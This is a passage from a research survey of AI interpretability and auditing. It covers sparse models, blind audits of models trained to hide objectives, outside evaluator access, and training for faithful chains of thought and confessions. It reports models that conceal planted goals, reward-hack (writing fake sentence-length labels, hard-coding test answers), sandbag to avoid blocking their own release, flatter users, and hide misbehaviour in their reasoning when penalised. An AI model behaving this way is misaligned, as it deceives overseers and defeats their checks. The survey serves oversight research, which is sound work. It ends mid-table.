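Suppose these losses are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002. Recovery is then 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8, so the rule accounts for most of what the weight does. A good rule must have a recovery of at least 0.75 and cover no more than half of the text. If the weight works only where the rule does not apply, recovery must be 0.25 or less.

On new text, rules for when a weight matters reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training text, the pass rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Training never rewarded weights for being easy to describe, so this is a held-out measure, and it supports the claim that sparse models are easier to understand. But a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does, and most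 of the weights had no adequate rule.

### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because their scattered nonzero weights don't form the solid blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. Gao and colleagues note that an Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies such blocks, but only about 60 trillion otherwise. They expect nobody to train a frontier model this way.

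For a model of fixed size, setting more of the weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at each layer. During training, they also ran hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, and rewarded them for giving the same answers as the dense model.

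In one test, changing the sparse model's activation for quotation mark type from double to single, and sending that change across the bridge, made the dense model much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar change to an activation that distinguishes "while True" from "return True" had a weaker effect.

Bridges partly avoid Rudin's objection to explaining a model with a simpler imitation, because the test intervenes on the original model. The test shows that the translated change can control the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same circuit. *Parasite Features* gives reason for caution here, since a linear map can connect an activation to an output that the activation doesn't normally affect.

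Sheng and Fu's results show how hard it is to establish that two models share a circuit. They trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in short logical proofs, then compared the circuits. The overlap in attention heads was high when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but fell sharply when ties were broken at random. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

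For oversight, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Even that may need far larger circuits than those found so far. In a comment on leogao's forum post announcing the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asks how the method could scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

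### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons in ordinary models are mostly not tangled, contrary to a belief that partly underlies the case for sparse training. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a *pole*. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles seem to have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

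On this view, many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts had started with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. The percentages are preliminary and depend on how much weight the researcher gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

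Other studies support parts of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of a Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

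They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so a reader could still understand them. But an explanation with many parts can be too long to use, even if each part is readable.

That problem may grow with scale. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In its test of one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons on each token raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

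Readable neurons don't guarantee readable connections. Layers pass information through a shared list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition occurs there even if it doesn't occur in the neurons. As a result, two components that never work together can have a large weight between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls these *interference weights* and explains that they can make a connection appear to have a role it doesn't have. According to the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, weight-sparse training is attractive mainly because it rules out such weights.

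If Cammarata is right, special training is no longer needed to give neurons a clear meaning, but it may still help people trace how the neurons work together. An advantage of ordinary neurons is that researchers can study them in models people use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text, without further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped auditors find hidden behaviour.

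*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose whole networks towards monitoring models for misbehaviour and investigating its causes. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers need ways to detect problems from activations before anyone can fully explain the network.

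## Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

In a *blind audit*, one team trains a model to pursue a particular objective and conceal it, and other teams who don't know the objective try to find it. Because the first team knows the objective, it can check what the others missed. Researchers usually can't do this when they inspect an ordinary model for misbehaviour, because nobody knows the right answer. The auditing teams can look inside the network, but they may also read its training data or talk to it, so the exercise shows whether interpretability adds anything to these easier methods.

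### A model trained to please its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit of this kind. The planted objective concerned *reward models*, networks that learn to imitate human judgement and then score a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic's researchers planted it in Claude 3.5 Haiku as follows:

1. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.
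2. They trained the model on artificial documents claiming that reward models really have these biases.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the 52.
4. Alongside this, they trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The model also exploited biases that it had never practised exploiting. The 52 behaviours are linked only by what the model had learned about them, which is that reward models score them highly. Its use of the unpractised ones, which serve as a held-out test, therefore suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well rather than 47 separate habits.

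### Three teams out of four

Each team first investigated freely. Anthropic then revealed one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. Three of the four teams gave the right answer. In the team that did best, one researcher found the crucial evidence in 90 minutes.

That evidence was the small part of the training data that described the biases. Once a team had it, they could read the full list in the data or ask the model for everything it knew about reward model biases. Anthropic did not let the fourth team see the training data, and that team failed. Anthropic says four teams are too few for a firm comparison. Also, a flaw that arises by accident may not come with documents that explain it.

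Auditors did find clues by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and wrote that the chocolate added depth of flavour. When asked, it rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the start of a private note and let the model continue, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

### What interpretability added

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into patterns. They gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the patterns that became active. One pattern activated most strongly on training text about reward model biases.

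When the researchers typed the same sentence into a search tool that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, it found the documents equally well. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the researchers hadn't needed to look inside the model to find them. The method had first looked like a way to extract something that the model knew but wouldn't say.

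Another comparison is more favorable to interpretability. Suppose an auditor has noticed only that the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text returns more recipes. But the patterns active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward model biases as well as some for cooking. The researchers switched these bias patterns on and off and found that they were part of why the model added chocolate. A search of the training data can't provide this kind of evidence about what produced the output. Anthropic still concluded that the work doesn't settle whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

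### 56 models and an automated auditor

People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the model's hidden objective, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models as auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this from one model with planted behaviour to 56, all based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

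The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before further training, document-trained models revealed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations. The researchers then trained the models to hide the behaviour. One version of this training had the model imitate answers with the revealing parts edited out, and a stricter version also penalised revealing answers.

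The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The auditor tried each tool in 896 audits, 16 per model. Three of the tools get unusual text out of the model. One has it continue a document with no chat format, one has it write the *user's* next message, and one writes the first words of its answer for it. In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and runs them all.

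| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Continuing a document, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, in batches | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, not in batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

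None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The five tools that read or change activations helped only with document-trained models that had the milder secrecy training, averaging 46.9% success against 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference with conversation-trained models that had the same secrecy training. With the stricter training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed the tools on 12 of the models, all with the milder training, so some of the gain may come from tuning the tools to those models.

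Some tools succeeded on particular models in ways the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. Auditors using only chat found this in 1 of 16 audits. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because several of the active patterns were about AI governance and the auditor asked about them. However, two of the batch tools found it in 15. No tool that used activations helped with a model that gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 15 of 16 audits for the document-trained version and 14 for the other, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

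How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool used to find it. Auditors who had the model continue documents found more than 80% of the behaviours planted through documents, which makes sense because those models had learned from text in the same form. When models were trained on conversations and given the stricter secrecy training, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anthropic's 2025 model had also learned its biases from documents, so it may have been an easier target than it seemed.

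### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time when it is there and never raises a false alarm. If an audit finds nothing, the chance that the model still has a hidden behaviour is

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%.

With a success rate of 22.2%, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour only from 10% to 8%. Finding something is much stronger evidence, provided that the auditor can confirm it. But every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the auditor always makes ten guesses, so we can't use the benchmark to measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

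### Good tools that don't help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an auditor. In one of these tests, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each tool's output pointed to it. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to improve the audits, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons:

- *Underuse.* In two thirds of the audits that offered the single-prompt version of document continuation, the auditor never used it. The batch version helped partly because it did the work automatically.
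- *Distraction.* Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on false leads. An auditor that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as one with no extra tool.
- *Failure to draw the conclusion.* One model wrote code that recognised the test cases for an impossible problem and returned the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found patterns about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

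The last reason shows what is wrong with the tool's own score. Someone who already knows the answer can easily see that a pattern about contest formats is relevant, but an auditor has to come up with the answer. The gap may shrink with better auditors, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools.

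Conversation is not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game, in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not sufficient.

### Planted and natural behaviour

Narrow training like that used in AuditBench changes a small part of a model's activations, and researchers can often read that change directly. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge gradually from ordinary training. Planting a behaviour can also introduce unintended faults. An error in the data for the stricter secrecy training taught some of the first AuditBench models to make up the user's replies, and the researchers had to retrain them and repeat the experiments.

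Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second. With 10 and 2 the results run from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced that to 1 in 30, so the misleading names largely caused the mistake.

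Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test of the tools. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also query one of three tools that describe activations: a sparse autoencoder, an *activation oracle* (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or a *natural-language autoencoder* (which describes an activation in words). All three had been useful in audits of planted behaviour, but none improved the predictions here, even after the researchers tried other predictors and had another model optimise overnight how the predictor used each tool.

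The tools' descriptions usually included both the behaviour and what the edit would change, but rarely a causal link between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included this link in 0.6% of cases. Probes have the same limitation.

The result doesn't show that interpretability fails on natural behaviour in general. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, because those could come close to running the experiment itself. Switching patterns on and off, which is one such method, was the most convincing part of Anthropic's audit. The task also differed from an audit, where the hard part is often discovering that a behaviour exists. Here the predictor could already read the behaviour in the conversation. Still, success on planted behaviour is a poor guide to whether interpretability will succeed on every kind of inspection.

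Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, by contrast, reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. The tool's developers chose which cases to report and gave no count of the times it missed something, so this example shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

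### Interpretability in system cards

Developers now audit some models before release and publish the findings in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Bricken, Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 for sycophancy, hidden goals and other problems before releasing it.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports a deeper analysis of the network's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then estimated which patterns mattered from how sensitive the output was to each one. The patterns' labels include "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic also reports that when the model cheated on a training task, a natural-language autoencoder showed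 that the model was internally considering how to avoid detection.

This is useful to an overseer because it applies to a model that nobody designed to be explained. It also gives researchers a reason to suspect a particular behaviour, which they can then test. But a label such as "avoiding suspicion" is an interpretation, and unlike in a blind audit, nobody knows the right answer.

### What outside assessors can see

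Most of these methods need access that only the developer can give. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning text.

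OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, test results; six people for four months |
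| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions saved during the run, its transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning text, selected tests and many transcripts; six weeks |

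Goodfire is the only one whose described task is to analyse model internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company, which may make readers doubt Goodfire's independence. Transluce mentions using some of its own tools in its announcement but doesn't promise access to activations.

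OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, can ask for redactions, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, which readers will need to judge a report that finds nothing wrong.

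## Language models trained to explain their own answers

Some outside assessors can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. This text is easier to follow than a circuit or a list of activations. But ordinary training mostly rewards the final answer, so the text may not faithfully describe how the model reached it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the cue caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it.

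Models with no special training rarely mention a cue that changed their answer. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on exam questions with cues pointing to wrong answers. When a cue determined the answer, the model said so about 8% of the time. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A second language model read each chain of thought and recognised only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer.

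We can't use these figures to compare 2025 with 2026, because the models, tasks and ways of counting all differ. Model size alone doesn't seem to help. In one of Hase and Potts's tests, the open model Qwen3 scored about 35% with either 4 billion or 235 billion weights.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than other models, although the cited study tested only one type of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested ordinary questions with no planted hints and found less unfaithful reasoning in such models, but still some.

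### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts train models on a property called *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answer to a changed input. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), has five steps:

1. *Pair the inputs.* Take a question with a cue and the same question without it. Each question has only two possible answers.
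2. *Run the model on both*, keeping its chain of thought and its answers.
3. *Ask a simulator.* Another language model sees the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer. It predicts what the model will answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful.
4. *Rewrite the failures.* If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain of thought to state the cue's influence openly. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
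5. *Train the model* to write the good version and avoid the bad one.

The model goes through up to six rounds of this. Leaving out a small constant, the loss for each pair of texts is

−R × log p(good text) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad text)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a text together with its answer. R is 5 if the chain of thought made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction, so those examples count for more.

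Suppose R is 5 and the model gives the good text a probability of 0.2 and the bad one 0.5. These numbers are invented, and real probabilities for whole texts are far smaller. The loss is 8.05 + 1.39 = 9.44. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 3.47 + 0.45 = 3.92.

The loss doesn't penalise the model for following a cue, and could encourage it to. The simulator seldom predicts that a cue affected the answer unless the chain of thought mentions it, so the examples with extra weight are mostly ones where the model followed the cue. Hase and Potts warn that a weight above 5 can make models follow cues more often, though at 5 the rate stayed roughly constant for large enough models.

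### The donut

In one example, a woman eats the last donut, which her husband had said he would have in the morning, and then teases him about it. The user asks gpt-oss-120b whether this was morally unacceptable. The model answers yes without a cue, but no when the user adds "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?"

Before training, the model wrote that eating the donut was minor, perhaps rude, but probably not unacceptable. Hase and Potts say this text doesn't mention the user's opinion. The example they print does mention it, but doesn't indicate that it affected the answer. A reader would conclude that the model treats eating the donut as a small matter, and would expect it to answer no even without the user's opinion.

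After training, the model writes that it would answer yes because eating the donut was inconsiderate, given that the husband had said he was saving it. It then adds, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers no. The model is as sycophantic as before, but a reader can now see the sycophancy in its explanation.

### What improved

On the sentence task, the simulator's detection of cue influence rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms (wrongly concluding that the cue changed the answer) below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because if the model's explanations always attributed the answer to the cue, the simulator would detect every real case but would also raise a false alarm whenever the cue had no effect.

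Most of the other results combine the two kinds of error in one score:

√(share of real influence detected × share of other cases correctly cleared)

A simulator that always predicted influence would score 0, and one that caught 12% of real cases with no false alarms would score 35%. The table shows this score as a percentage. For the last three rows, Hase and Potts trained a smaller model on general exam questions and tested it on other datasets.

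| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues for an answer | Qwen3-235B | 34 | 72 |
| Cues against an answer | Qwen3-235B | 53 | 57 |
| Science questions | gpt-oss-20b | 55 | 90 |
| Everyday ethics | gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 64 |
| Medical exam questions | gpt-oss-20b | 25 | 72 |

Prompting for faithful explanations worked less well than training for them. In one prompt, Hase and Potts gave Qwen3-235B Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation and told it to comply. The best prompt described the simulation test itself and raised the score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

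They also compared rewriting with reinforcement learning alone, in which the model writes eight chains of thought for each question and training favours those that help the simulator. On cues the model hadn't seen in training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%, although both used the same reward. Reinforcement learning also took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two, and it lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187 on average. One likely reason reinforcement learning did worse is that it can reward an admission only after the model happens to write one, whereas the rewriter supplies one.

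### Reasons, or one kind of cue

These gains could mean that the model learned to report its reasons, or only to report one kind of cue. It learned more than a list of phrases, since the effect carried over to new subjects and, in other tests, to cues it had never seen (first and last three table rows). The low rate of false alarms shows that it doesn't just mention every cue, and that what it writes depends on whether the cue changed its answer.

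But the effect didn't carry over to cues *against* an answer, such as a comment in the question that marks one option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained the model directly on these cues, it learned the training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions barely rose. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have had little trouble with these cues.

Another experiment reversed the pairs, so that the cue was only in the changed question. The model then had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it, with nothing in its input to indicate which cue would appear. It picked one at random, and when it picked wrong, its explanation didn't help the simulator. Standard training avoids this problem because the cue is in the original question and is nearly always what the explanation should mention.

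Hase and Potts also tried more general changes by having a language model write a related question. One original question was whether "a man with a backpack looks upon white objects on the ground" implies that he is hiking. The model said no, because he might be on a street. The simulator therefore predicted a yes if the man were on a mountain trail, but the model still said no. After training, the model explained that he might just be standing there, and the simulator predicted its answer correctly.

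This is closer to what people want from an explanation, but accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four main datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Accuracy didn't improve on general exam questions. Hase and Potts trained separately for cues and for general changes, and neither kind of training helped with the other.

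The evidence favours the narrower reading. The models seem to have learned to check whether something in the prompt points to an answer, and to write down whether they are following it. That is useful, but it covers only part of an explanation. In the donut example, the model writes what it would have answered without the cue, and the simulator can copy that answer. The test does not check whether the model would have answered yes because the husband had said he was saving the donut. Checking this would require changing that detail of the story.

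The training may also have changed how the model reaches its answers. One question is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model just gave that answer. Afterwards, it works out that the pull would double and writes that the comment "seems wrong physically", but follows the comment anyway. The model may not have done this calculation before training, even silently. If so, the explanation could still be faithful to the trained model but would tell us little about the original one.

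### Admitting to cheating before learning to cheat

Turpin and colleagues addressed a more specific danger, *reward hacking*, in which a model gets the reward during reinforcement learning without doing the task. *Verbalization fine-tuning* trains the model to disclose this behavior, and it takes place before the model has learned the particular hack.

They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on two cues. In one, a black square appeared next to each correct answer in the prompt's worked examples and next to a wrong answer in the real question. When a cue influenced the model's answer but its reasoning didn't mention the cue, another language model took the reasoning Llama had given without the cue and edited it to acknowledge the influence. They then trained Llama to imitate the edited text.

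The next stage was reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward, which the model received for giving the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. The reward did not depend on the model's chain of thought. This stage included five cues that the fine-tuning hadn't covered, and the table shows the averages for those five. An undetected hack is an answer that follows the cue without the model acknowledging it.

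| Training before the faulty reward | Influence admitted before | Influence admitted after | Undetected hacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| To admit their influence | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time. Training a model to ignore cues worked at first, but the faulty reward undid it, and by then the model almost never admitted that it was following them. The habit of admitting a cue's influence survived because it was compatible with the reward.

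The 94% is less impressive than it looks because, by the end, the cues determined nearly every answer, so a model that always admitted influence would be right nearly every time. Turpin and colleagues checked earlier versions for this problem by averaging two rates, the share of real influence the model admitted and the share of other cases in which it rightly admitted nothing. This average, for which chance is 50%, rose from 68% to 77% and then fell to 57% as the model began to admit influence almost every time. The admissions also became less informative, and the model often mentioned a hint without explaining what it would have answered otherwise.

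Hase and Potts compared their own method, CST, with verbalization fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b. CST raised the combined score by 27 points, and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. The comparison was not independent, and it measured general cue detection rather than what persists under a faulty reward. The methods also evaluate a chain of thought differently. In verbalization fine-tuning, a judge checks whether the text attributes the answer to the cue, while CST tests whether a reader can use the text to predict the model's behavior.

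Turpin and colleagues warn that their method, which encourages a model to write about reward hacks, could lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed. This risk arises on hard tasks, where a model may need its chain of thought to work out how to cheat.

### Labels from interventions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got their training labels from automated tests of the model, not from explanations written by people. In one task, they asked Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A", then asked it again without the hint. They used the result, such as "the answer changes to C", as the label. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these labels from the question with the hint, and left the original unchanged.

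They also trained explainers to answer two kinds of question about the model's internal activations. The first kind was about the result of an interchange intervention, such as whether inserting activations from "Rome is the capital of" would change the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" to "Italy". The second was about what kind of text strongly activates a given pattern, with automatically generated descriptions as the labels.

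The table shows how often each explainer predicted the full result for Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

When asked directly, the untrained model said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but the answer changed in about half. It underestimated the hint's influence, much as untrained chains of thought leave out cues.

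Li and colleagues conclude that a model has *privileged access* to its own workings, because a trained copy explained it better than a different model did. In the task about patterns of activations, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B even did better than the version with 70 billion weights. But the results for hints may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B can answer the question without the hint, and the original will probably give the same answer, so the copy could make good predictions without any insight into why the hint works. This explanation is less plausible for replaced activations, where the copy's advantage was also smaller.

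The labels for hints and replaced activations are true by design, since each one records what happened in an experiment. The descriptions of activation patterns are less reliable, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they are noisy. Whether a new explanation is true depends on how well the explainer generalises. Because training improves the explainer and leaves the original model unchanged, the method is closer to inspection than construction. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

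### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves the chain of thought alone. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, the *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. The model receives a separate reward for the confession's honesty, which does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and receive more for admitting it.

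OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 8.8% if it misbehaved half the time and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

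One experiment used a poor judge for both rewards. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge's verdicts on the letters became less accurate, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

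*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model that cheats on a task might still admit it in a confession. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while cheating fools the judge 50% of the time. Cheating then earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but an admission is easy to write and check because the model can point to the line where it cheated. If the judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

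The forum reply *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* agrees that the claim in its title is probably true today but doubts that it will last. If a model writes that everything is fine, or confesses only to something trivial, the judge has to check the whole answer to find out whether that is true, and honesty would then lose its advantage. This seems right for a model that can predict which lies will work. The letter experiment can't settle the question because a miscounted sentence is easy to verify.

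Confessions also differ from chains of thought in that they report whether the model broke a rule, not what produced its answer. In one test, the model read that a score above 50% would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues treat most of these cases as borderline, but an overseer would especially want to know the motive. On tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, monitors given confessions often did worse than monitors given the chain of thought.

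Barak and colleagues also note that a model might answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem nobody asked about. One lasting advantage of confessions is that they worked even when the model had produced no chain of thought.

### Rewarding disclosure and penalising thoughts

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) found that penalising a model for bad thoughts in its chain of thought can teach it to hide them and keep misbehaving.

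Rewarding disclosure also optimises what a model writes, but creates a different incentive. Suppose cheating on a task earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average. The table compares a penalty of 1 for writing about cheating with a bonus of 0.5 for an accurate report, whether or not it admits cheating. The numbers are invented.

| What the model does | With the penalty | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
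| Cheats and admits it | 0 | 1.5 |
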